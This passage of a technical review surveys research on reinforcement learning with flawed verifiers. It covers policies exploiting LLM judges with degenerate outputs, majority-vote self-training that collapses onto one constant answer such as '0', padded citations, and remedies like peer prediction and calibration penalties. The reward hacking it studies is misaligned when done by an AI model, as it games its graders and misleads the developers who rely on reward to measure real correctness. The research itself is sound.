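
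The experiment probably overstates the harm from a fixed answer key. The researchers chose the wrong answers from the policy's current responses throughout training, so the policy could always match them. A fixed wrong answer stops mattering if the policy stops giving it.

Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy on the mislabeled problems at first rose almost as fast as on the correctly labeled ones, and fell behind only later. They attribute the early rise to shared parameters, since what the model learns from correct labels also helps it with the mislabeled problems. A short pilot run could therefore end before the damage appears.

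In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with the type of verifier error most similar to approving a modal answer. For each selected problem, they sampled 96 responses and replaced the reference answer with the most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science kept their gains even when 70% of the references were replaced. This result seems to contradict Zhu and Kang.

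Part of the disagreement is about what counts as robust. A model can improve on its starting point and still fall short of what it would have learned from correct references. The planted errors may also have been less common than intended, because Rahman and colleagues used an automatic checker to decide which answers were wrong. If 16.4% of those answers were actually correct, as in the set that Zhu and Kang cleaned, a nominal error rate of 70% would actually be about 59%. Rahman and colleagues also used a lower learning rate and a small KL penalty, which both limit how far a policy can move toward an error.

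### Which error a policy learns first

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the published studies that the harm from a verifier's error depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Lyu and colleagues tested whether one can predict this before training. They studied 14 families of degenerate output, responses that make no real attempt at the problem but that some LLM judges accept.

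They express exposure as the expected number of rewarded responses per training step. With 256 responses per step, it is

$$x = 256 \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that belong to the family. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such outputs on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses qualified, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03.

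The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy before each run on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, with some replaced by degenerate outputs. Each family of degenerate outputs made up 0.3% of the examples for one version of the policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for a third. This made the policy's initial tendency to produce each family independent of the judge's weaknesses.

The 36 main GRPO runs used seven judges. Four judges each graded six runs, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. Three more judges, which the researchers held back to test whether the result transferred, together graded nine runs on hard problems. The remaining three runs were controls with nothing planted. The starting policy solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Lyu and colleagues counted a family as exploited when its accepted wrong outputs rose by at least 5 percentage points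 in two successive evaluations.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the family it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the false positive rate (FPR) multiplied by the policy's starting frequency for that family. That family had the highest FPR in only six runs, and in five it ranked first on neither FPR nor starting frequency.

On the 24 runs with the first four judges, the researchers also measured how often each score ranked an exploited family above an unexploited one. A random score would do so 50% of the time. Exposure did so 97.4% of the time, FPR 93.7%, the policy's starting frequency 84.7% and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers 37.9%. FPR alone is therefore a good guide to which errors a policy may exploit, but a weaker guide to which it will exploit first.

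Exposure also predicted the timing. In the main runs, the first exploitation appeared after roughly

$$t \approx 281\,x^{-1.03}$$

steps, so doubling the exposure about halved the delay. No family with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of training.

The researchers tested these predictions in six further runs, each with only two planted families, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted exploitation of one family and either FPR or starting frequency predicted exploitation of the other. In all six runs, the model exploited the family that exposure predicted, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one family by rule, and in three of these, exposure correctly predicted which family the model would exploit next.

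Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploitation. In several runs, another family, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first. Once one exploit makes up most of a group, only an output with a higher acceptance rate can grow relative to it.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore stood out more on hard problems, where its advantage was about 2.6 times as large. A refined score takes this into account by including $q_0$, the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts:

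$$\frac{\hat{p}\,(\text{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

The score ranked exploited families above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time. It is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the policy's average response.

One can infer from these results that a high-prior answer is dangerous because the policy already produces it often. In the earlier example, a familiar error makes up 20% of responses, and the verifier accepts it 30% of the time. With 256 responses per step, its exposure is about 15, eight times the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation, and the error occurs without being planted. By the refined score, the error would become more likely on hard questions, where the verifier accepts only a fifth of all responses, and less likely on easy ones, where the verifier accepts nearly two thirds.

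This is still an inference, because Lyu and colleagues tested only one small policy, and they tested degenerate outputs planted by fine-tuning, not plausible wrong answers. The planted outputs could also earn reward on any problem, as could a constant answer such as "no". But a familiar wrong name or number usually fits only one question, so the policy may have more trouble learning it as a general habit.

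### Training against model verifiers

In other experiments, researchers trained policies against model verifiers whose errors had not been introduced deliberately. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-stage verifier. A rule-based checker graded each response, and a model reviewed the ones it rejected. Adding the model made sense because rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct responses on average, and more as the policies became stronger.

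Some of these model verifiers raised final accuracy by more than 3 points over rules alone. With others, the policy learned to write responses that the verifier wrongly accepted. Its training reward then rose without a matching rise in correct answers, as measured by a gold reward that the researchers computed with help from GPT-4o.

The verifier the researchers trained was more vulnerable than the general model it came from, but it graded fixed answers better. On responses that the rules had rejected, its precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.62, compared with 0.68 and 0.49 for the original model. Lyu and colleagues later trained policies against both, and exposure accounted for the difference. On hard problems, the original model's highest exposure exceeded 1.92 only in the one run where the policy exploited it.

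Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a more extreme failure. Their judge accepted near-empty responses, the policy began to write little else, and training collapsed. They then trained a new judge with additional examples of responses cut off after their opening and labeled "wrong". It rejected almost all near-empty responses. But these examples teach a judge to notice a missing answer, so they give no reason to expect it to reject a complete and plausible wrong answer.

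In mathematics, the gold reward usually covers only the final answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can also score the reasons exactly. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request and cites the facts that decided the outcome. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, the program can work out every minimal set of facts that would settle each decision. The gold score rewards citing the facts that matter and leaving out the rest.

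The researchers weakened this verifier in seven ways. One version checked only whether the decision was right. Another checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, and a third checked for the necessary facts but ignored superfluous ones. The other four misread citations at random, confused related facts, used an outdated set of rules, or used an LLM judge for grading.

Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, starting from a gold score of 0.731. The table compares three of the weakened verifiers with the exact one:

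| Verifier | Selection error | Score it gave after training | Gold score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | same as gold | 0.871 |
| Decision only | 50% | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Facts are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Necessary facts present, extras ignored | 13% | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The decision-only verifier works like an ordinary answer checker. The policy almost always got the decision right, so every response in a group earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The quality of the reasons declined slightly, which the verifier could not detect.

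The two verifiers in the bottom rows did more harm because the policy could raise its reward by padding its responses with unnecessary facts. In one example from late in training, it cited eight facts when three determined the answer. Padding resembles a constant answer because a response that cites nearly everything passes these verifiers whatever the request.

Selection error alone does not predict how much harm a verifier does. The decision-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less harm than either verifier that rewarded padding. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore combine selection error with two other measurements: whether the verifier scores responses too high or too low on average, and how often all the responses in a group earn the same reward.

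Some imperfect verifiers did no harm. Training with the LLM judge worked about as well as training on the exact score. A verifier that confused related facts had a selection error of only 3%, and the policy trained with it ended at 0.844, within the range of the runs with the exact verifier. However, training with the verifier that rewarded any sufficient set of facts lowered the gold score in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the loss varied between setups.

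### Differences between models

Most of this evidence comes from small policies and one model family. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. The policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

The harm from wrong reference answers can depend on the model being trained. When Rahman and colleagues replaced reference answers with the model's most frequent mistakes, Llama models deteriorated once half the references were wrong, while Qwen models tolerated 70%. On mathematics, Llama's training reward barely changed with the share of wrong references, which suggests that it learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

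Earlier training seems to explain much of this difference. After further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning on worked solutions, Llama3.2-3B also improved when 70% of its references were wrong. Qwen deteriorated on graph puzzles, which ordinary pretraining data barely covers, when 50% of its references were wrong. Its robustness on mathematics may therefore not extend to subjects that its training data covers less well.

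Flawed verifiers can also disrupt the training of larger models. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and again saw delays, plateaus and a collapse. Zhu and Kang trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters to turn questions into database queries. They used 600 examples from an existing data set, 372 of which contained real human annotation errors, and a corrected version of the same examples. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. The researchers did not test whether the models already favored the incorrect answers.

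## Training runs that reward the model's own most common answer

Rahman and colleagues corrupted an answer key by replacing correct answers with the model's most frequent mistakes. Majority-vote reward has the same effect on every question where the model's most common answer is wrong, except that its answer key changes as the model changes.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. Each training step draws 16 problems, samples 32 responses to each, and takes a vote for each problem among the responses with a readable final answer. After one update, the next step takes new votes using the updated policy. Voting adds almost no compute, because ordinary RLVR also samples many responses per problem.

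### Where the vote leads on a single question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens if the policy keeps training on one question. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the modal answer after $k$ rounds. Applying the tilted-policy formula once per round, with a penalty of strength $\beta$, gives

$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}.$$

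Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, 83%, and 93% over the first three rounds, and its probability approaches 1 as training continues.

The result assumes that the modal answer stays the same, that every update makes it more probable, and that the penalty is measured from the current policy in each round. If the penalty were always measured from the starting model, the answer's probability in this example would stop rising at 64%. But Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001, which is far too weak to stop the rise. Real updates also move only part of the way to each round's optimum, so the probability rises more slowly than in the formula. It levels off slightly below 100%, because a group in which all responses agree produces no update.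 At 98%, all 32 responses agree in about half of the groups.

If every question behaved this way independently, accuracy after training would equal the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was right before training. Suppose a model gives the right answer 45% of the time on average, and its most common answer is right on 60% of questions. Its accuracy would rise to 60% and stop there. Sharpening therefore raises accuracy on questions where the most common answer is already right and lowers it on the rest.

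He et al. tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with a reward for confidence instead of a vote. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Over 100 passes, this answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong.

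### Runs that ended on one answer

A model can easily agree with itself across many questions by giving the same answer to all of them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could fool a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. It would earn full reward on every problem, whereas a fixed answer key would reward it only where the listed answer is 0.

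Shafayat and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other competition problems. Its scores initially rose about as fast as they did in training with correct reference answers, and peaked at roughly double the starting score. On the hardest set, DAPO, the scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached with correct reference answers. They then fell sharply while the training reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem.

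Training against a fixed key, built once from the starting model's votes, stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, even though this key also contained wrong answers. The collapse therefore depended on the key changing with the policy, which lets the model earn reward by always giving the same answer.

Rahman and colleagues saw the predicted constant answer when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote reward. The model's temporary gains disappeared after about 500 steps, and by step 846 it reasoned sensibly but answered 0 to every question. For example, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed, $\tau_0/k$, and again answered 0. All its responses earned full reward because they agreed with each other. Unlike the model that wrote random text,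 this one could still solve the problems, but it no longer gave the solutions as its final answers.

A run can also stall without collapsing. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. Agreement among the model's responses rose much faster when the reward was based on majority vote than when it was based on the correct answers. With majority vote, accuracy levelled off once agreement neared its maximum, at around step 125. The final score was 22.1%, up from 7.5% before training. Training on the correct answers gave 62.7%, which is an upper bound because the model was tested on the same problems.

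He et al. made the broadest comparison, tuning five label-free rewards by varying the sampling temperature, update batch size, KL penalty and number of responses. Nearly every setting improved the model at first and later degraded it, and training collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

Some of these rewards measure the policy's confidence instead of agreement, and He et al. give formulas that help explain how each fails. One reward is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Every extra token lowers the product, and the policy learned to write very short responses. Another increases as the average uncertainty per token falls, and the policy learned to pad its responses with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict.

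The starting model strongly affected how long training lasted. For seven models, He and colleagues recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards from the vote agreed with the correct ones, which ranged from step 34 to step 383. In separate training with correct references, models that had lasted longer under the vote generally improved more, with gains on AIME 2024 ranging from 0.4 to 17.1 percentage points.

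### Why wrong votes can cancel

The single-question theory does not fully explain the early gains. If training only made the model give its most common answer to each question more often, majority-vote accuracy could not rise. Yet Zuo and colleagues' method raised it from 66.4% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, so some of what the model learned on one problem must have helped it on others.

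Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the batch is the right unit to study. A training step adds up the parameter changes from many problems and applies the total. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A single wrong vote therefore does little damage, even on its own problem, but wrong votes matter if many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

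To test this, they calculated two updates from the same responses, one with majority-vote rewards and one with gold rewards, and measured the cosine between them. A cosine of 1 means that two updates point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed. But even two gold updates from different problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each update is specific to its problems. The researchers therefore split the problems into two halves and measured three cosines across them: vote against gold ($X$), gold against gold ($Y$) and vote against vote ($Z$). The corrected cosine is

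$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

which estimates how closely the two updates would agree in a very large batch. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $X$ was 0.399, $Y$ was 0.438 and $Z$ was 0.362. The raw figure of 0.399 looks poor, but the corrected cosine is about 1.

Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimates lay between 0.997 and 1.013, and every 95% interval included 1. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.) In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. By the researchers' first-order estimate, the update that rewarded the majority answer still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

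The gold updates for different problems partly share a direction, so they accumulate. The errors from wrong votes mostly cancelled because they were almost as unrelated to each other as updates from random rewards. A hundred vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 100 if they all point in the same direction, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated.

Wilson and colleagues then compared rewards with different kinds of error, all on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

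| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, about 30% flipped by a shared rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Match with one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
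| Learned reward model | not defined | 0.982 |

The shared rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones, so every error pushed the policy toward shorter responses. These errors nearly eliminated agreement with gold at a 20% error rate, while random flips at the same rate left it intact.

The last three rewards favor frequent answers, confident answers, or whatever a reward model has learned to prefer, on every question. Rewarding a match with a randomly chosen response is the closest to a verifier that approves likely answers, because each answer earns reward in proportion to its frequency. Even with a cosine of 0.961, this reward's update has a component perpendicular to the gold direction that is 28% of the update's length. A larger batch does not remove this component, because it comes from a preference that the questions share. Wilson and colleagues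 did not train a model with this reward, so its long-term effect is unknown.

The comparison also leaves out problems where the sampled responses were all right or all wrong, because gold rewards produce no update on those problems. When all the responses are wrong but their answers differ, majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. The reported cosine similarities therefore exclude some of the cases where majority vote does worst.

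### Gold rewards still ended ahead

The two kinds of training were not equivalent, even though they pushed the model in the same direction at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on the same sequence of problems. By step 20, accuracy on single responses to MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with gold. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold.

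Training on the majority vote therefore mostly made the model give its existing majority answer more reliably, but it also corrected some errors. Of 66 hard test problems with a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 had a correct majority answer by step 20, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Doubling the number of problems per batch did not close the gap, so errors within a single batch probably do not explain it. Errors at different steps may partly explain it, because they were slightly related (an average cosine of 0.03, versus 0.001 for a random reward) and accumulated a little faster over the nine steps measured than unrelated errors would have. The vote's reward also exceeded the policy's true accuracy by a margin that grew from 9 to 15 percentage points.

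### Short runs, small data sets and shared errors

The collapses happened much later in training than these measurements. Wilson and colleagues stopped their analysis at step 20, after 5,120 problems. Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, and until then it also improved about as fast as training with correct references. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but the two sets of results do not conflict over the early phase.

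The kind of error probably changes between the two phases. Early on, a policy might wrongly vote for 12 on one problem and 20 on another, and these errors have so little in common that they mostly cancel. Once "0" wins the vote on many problems, the errors all push the policy toward "0" and no longer cancel. This is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run into collapse, but they do expect majority vote to fail where the same misconception affects many questions. For example, a policy might name the same famous player in answer to most questions about football.

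Data set size also matters, though not because of repetition. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The policy saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest.

With few problems, a policy's responses to each one soon agree, leaving it nothing more to learn. A large set still contains problems on which its responses disagree, so any habit that increases agreement across all problems continues to earn reward. Measured by KL divergence, the policy trained on 32 problems also moved only about half as far from the starting model as the one trained on 512.

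Wilson et al., by contrast, expect errors to build up when training returns to the same problems. Both can be true if the errors become entrenched on those problems without spreading to others. He et al. trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still improved.

The two sides also differ on votes taken once from the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues found that these votes kept training stable with little loss of accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that they were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the gold update. Using them as a fixed answer key may therefore keep the model from being rewarded for a constant answer but slow learning in some settings.

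### Gains from random rewards

If a model can improve when nearly all its votes are wrong, the improvement may have little to do with whether the reward tracks correctness. In 2025, Shao et al. reported that random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. Rahman et al. and Wilson et al. both discuss this finding. The benefit appeared in Qwen models, and methods that work on one model family often fail on another.

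A random reward has a J of zero. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, training at J = 0 barely changed accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that the cosine between a random reward's update and the gold update stayed near zero at every batch size. Any large gain under a random reward must therefore come from something other than learning which answers are right. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that some studies understated their models' accuracy before training, which exaggerated the gains. Wilson and colleagues cite work suggesting that the model had already seen the test problems (contamination).

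Training can also strengthen a model's existing habits when the reward carries no information. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and it ignores further pushes on a token once the token's probability has moved too far in that direction, typically above 1.2 or below 0.8 times its old value. A token that started at 90% cannot reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but it can reach the lower one, at 72%. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but some of the downward pushes are ignored while all the upward ones count, so the token tends to become more likely. A token that started at 1% can reach both limits, so it lacks this upward tendency.

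Strengthening a model's usual way of working through a problem raises accuracy if that approach is good, but it could make errors more common if the model's usual answer to a kind of question is wrong. This mechanism cannot have operated in Rahman and colleagues' runs, because those runs made only one update per batch.

If a Qwen model scores better on mathematics after majority-vote training, that is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the votes. A matching run with random rewards would show how much of the gain occurs even when the rewards carry no information. Wilson and colleagues' cosines differ between the two rewards, at about 1 for the vote and 0 for random rewards. But they trained only a Qwen model, which they list as a limitation, and did no run with random rewards.

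### Narrowing with correct rewards

Majority vote is an extreme case of a tendency that also appears when the rewards are correct. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR by sampling thousands of responses per problem and checking whether any was correct. They tested ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long RLVR training, on 11 benchmarks. It solved 48 problems that its base model missed, but missed 175 that the base model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. If chance alone had decided which problems changed, gains and losses should have been about equal.

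To find out whether the training method was responsible, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and the other was DAPO's reinforcement learning method. The table shows how many problems each model gained and lost, with 256 attempts per problem:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning, gained | Fine-tuning, lost | RLVR, gained | RLVR, lost |
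|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

On these three benchmarks, fine-tuning widened the range of problems the model could solve and RLVR narrowed it. The result was less consistent on small competition sets. On AIME 2025, for example, the RLVR model gained two problems and lost none.

Some of the lost solutions may have been lucky guesses. On AIME 2024, an earlier version of ProRL solved 25 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, while its base model solved 28. Blind guessing would find nearly every answer in that many attempts, which is why Wen and colleagues also graded the reasoning.

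Rahman and colleagues found less evidence of narrowing. After training on only eight problems, most of their models improved both with a single attempt and with up to 16. This does not contradict Wu and colleagues, who found losses among answers so rare that finding them takes hundreds or thousands of attempts.

Wu and colleagues also measured the entropy of each model's final answers to the same problem. For the earlier ProRL model, it fell from 1.30 to 0.66 on average, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Part of the drop in entropy comes from losing wrong answers, so it is not harmful in itself. Entropy at each token rose slightly over the same training, from 0.44 to 0.52. A model can therefore vary its wording more while reaching fewer different answers, and a developer who monitors only token entropy would miss the narrowing.

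The losses can grow as training continues. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, the share of OlympiadBench problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. A correct verifier does not prevent this, partly because of sampling. If the policy finds the right answer to a problem once in 1,000 attempts, that answer appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses. The verifier cannot reward it in the other groups. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems can make the right answer even rarer.

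## Remedies and how well they have been tested

A developer can change the questions, the rule that turns answers into reward, the verifier, or the update that follows a verdict. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of verifier error, so a remedy's success in its test is weak evidence that it would work against other kinds.

### Balancing and pairing questions

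The simplest remedy for an unbalanced answer key is to use equal numbers of each answer. If a developer keeps 100 "no" questions and 100 "yes" questions, a policy that always answers "no" earns 0.50 instead of 0.90, while the solver from the earlier example still earns 0.85. To avoid discarding 800 questions, the developer can give each "yes" question nine times the weight of a "no" question.

Balancing worked in the earlier runs on hospital readmissions and on training a verifier, all of which used correct labels. Those runs show that balancing helps with a skewed answer key, but it cannot stop a faulty verifier from approving wrong answers.

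Balancing can also lower accuracy on the original mix of questions, because a policy trained on balanced questions learns to follow the evidence alone. In the opening example, following the evidence alone gave 83% accuracy on the original mix, compared with 90% for always saying "no". An answer key that is balanced overall can still be lopsided within a topic, for example if "no" is right for most football questions.

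Pairing also addresses guessing from the topic. Each question has a nearly identical partner with a different answer, as with a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A guess based on the topic then gets exactly one of the two right. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, a constant answer scores zero, a coin flip 0.25 and the 85% solver 0.72.

Researchers have used such pairs mostly for testing. Deng and colleagues did train on them in REAL, which pairs each claim with a copy that lacks the evidence, but they used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Pairs also take a lot of work to make, because someone has to change each question just enough to change its answer.

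### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction rules work without an answer key by paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) designed such a rule for crowd workers, who could save effort by approving every item. The rule pays a worker for matching another worker on the same task, then subtracts the agreement expected from their answering habits on other tasks.

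Suppose two workers choose between two possible answers and say "no" on shares $a$ and $b$ of the tasks. Their chance agreement is $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. If the first worker always says "no", then $a = 1$ and chance agreement is $b$. The two workers then agree whenever the second says "no", which is also a share $b$ of the tasks. The first worker's payment is therefore $b - b = 0$, whatever the other worker does.

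The table shows the rule applied to questions where the correct answer is "no" 90% of the time. The solvers are right 85% of the time and make independent errors.

| The two workers | Agreement | Chance agreement | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always say "no" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both say "no" at random 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| One solves, the other always says "no" | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
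| Both solve | 0.745 | 0.657 | 0.088 |

A majority-vote reward depends only on the agreement column, where two workers earn the most by giving the same fixed answer to every question. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under their own rule, honest effort by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no worker gains by changing strategy alone. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more.

Subtracting the other worker's overall frequency of an answer from the match score for that answer gives the same average payment. This version would suit GRPO better, because GRPO cancels out any amount subtracted equally from every response to a prompt, such as the prompt averages that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted. In the opening example, "no" still had a 64% chance of being right when the evidence favored "yes" by five to one. If the other worker is always right, "no" then earns 0.64 − 0.90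 = −0.26 on average and "yes" earns 0.36 − 0.10 = 0.26. The rule therefore rewards following the evidence, even though "no" is still more likely to be right, and it reduces accuracy by as much as balancing does.

Later work rewards reports for their mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about another, so a constant answer earns nothing. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains that processing a report without adding information can only lower a suitable measure, so telling the truth earns the highest reward.

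According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), the standard measure of mutual information has no unbiased estimator from a finite sample, but a version based on determinants does. With two answers, one writes the probabilities of the four combinations of reports as a 2 × 2 matrix and takes the absolute value of its determinant. For the two solvers this gives

$$0.6525 \times 0.0925 - 0.1275 \times 0.1275 \approx 0.044,$$

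half the payment in the table. If one worker always says "no", a row of the matrix is zero, and so is the determinant.

These guarantees fail when workers share errors. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which scores language models with the determinant measure, assumes that the models' reports are independent once the truth is fixed, because the models run separately. But they can still have learned the same mistakes, and the judges on HealthBench shared far more errors than independence would predict.

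Suppose half the questions mention football, and two models answer "yes" to those and "no" to the rest, based only on that mention. They always agree, and chance agreement is 0.5, so their reward is 0.5, more than five times what the two solvers receive. The rule removes the reward for answers that are likely across all questions, but it can strongly reward answers that are likely for a particular topic.

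### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate model, the expert, to predict other models' answers. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ another model's answer, the score is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers, scored by a small expert model, to train it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on preferences from an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

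The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that a model can recover from planted deception, but not that the training corrects a model's usual mistakes. Qiu and colleagues also leave collusion between models as an open problem. A constant answer earns zero only if the expert's probabilities are accurate. If the true share of "no" is 90% but the expert expects 70%, and seeing a "no" raises its estimate to 90%, always saying "no" earns about 0.12 on average.

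Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It pays for answers that are more common than predicted. If a share $\bar{x}_k$ of respondents give answer $k$ and their average prediction (a geometric mean) was $\bar{y}_k$, the answer earns

$$\log \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k},$$

and a separate term rewards accurate predictions. If 30% say "yes" when respondents predicted 10%, "yes" earns 1.10 and "no" earns −0.25. If everyone says "no" and predicted this, the answer earns zero.

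Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this payment as a GRPO reward. Each true/false question came with a user's opinion, and 64 responses from the same model served as the respondents. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The reward used no labels but matched GRPO training on the correct answers. A simpler rule that also gives rarer answers a higher reward had the same effect.

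Two other runs, one with a different base model and one without the prediction term, collapsed onto a single answer. A unanimous group scores zero, but it also gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so a policy that becomes unanimous stays that way. The scoring can even reward movement toward unanimity. If 95% of responses answer "no" when they predicted 80%, "no" scores 0.17 and "yes" scores −1.39.

The main measure would not have revealed such a collapse, because a model that always gives the same answer never changes it. Mytsyk and colleagues detected the collapse because accuracy on their balanced questions fell to about 50%. They trained each configuration only once. A user's stated opinion is also an easier target than an error that most of the model's responses share.

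### Rewarding accurate confidence

Right-or-wrong rewards treat a lucky guess and a sure answer alike. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and subtract a penalty called the Brier score. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the best confidence is $q = p$, and the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the policy should still choose the answer most likely to be correct.

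Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The policy would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the penalty. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last two rows give averages across six other data sets for the model trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

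| Measure | Correctness only | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
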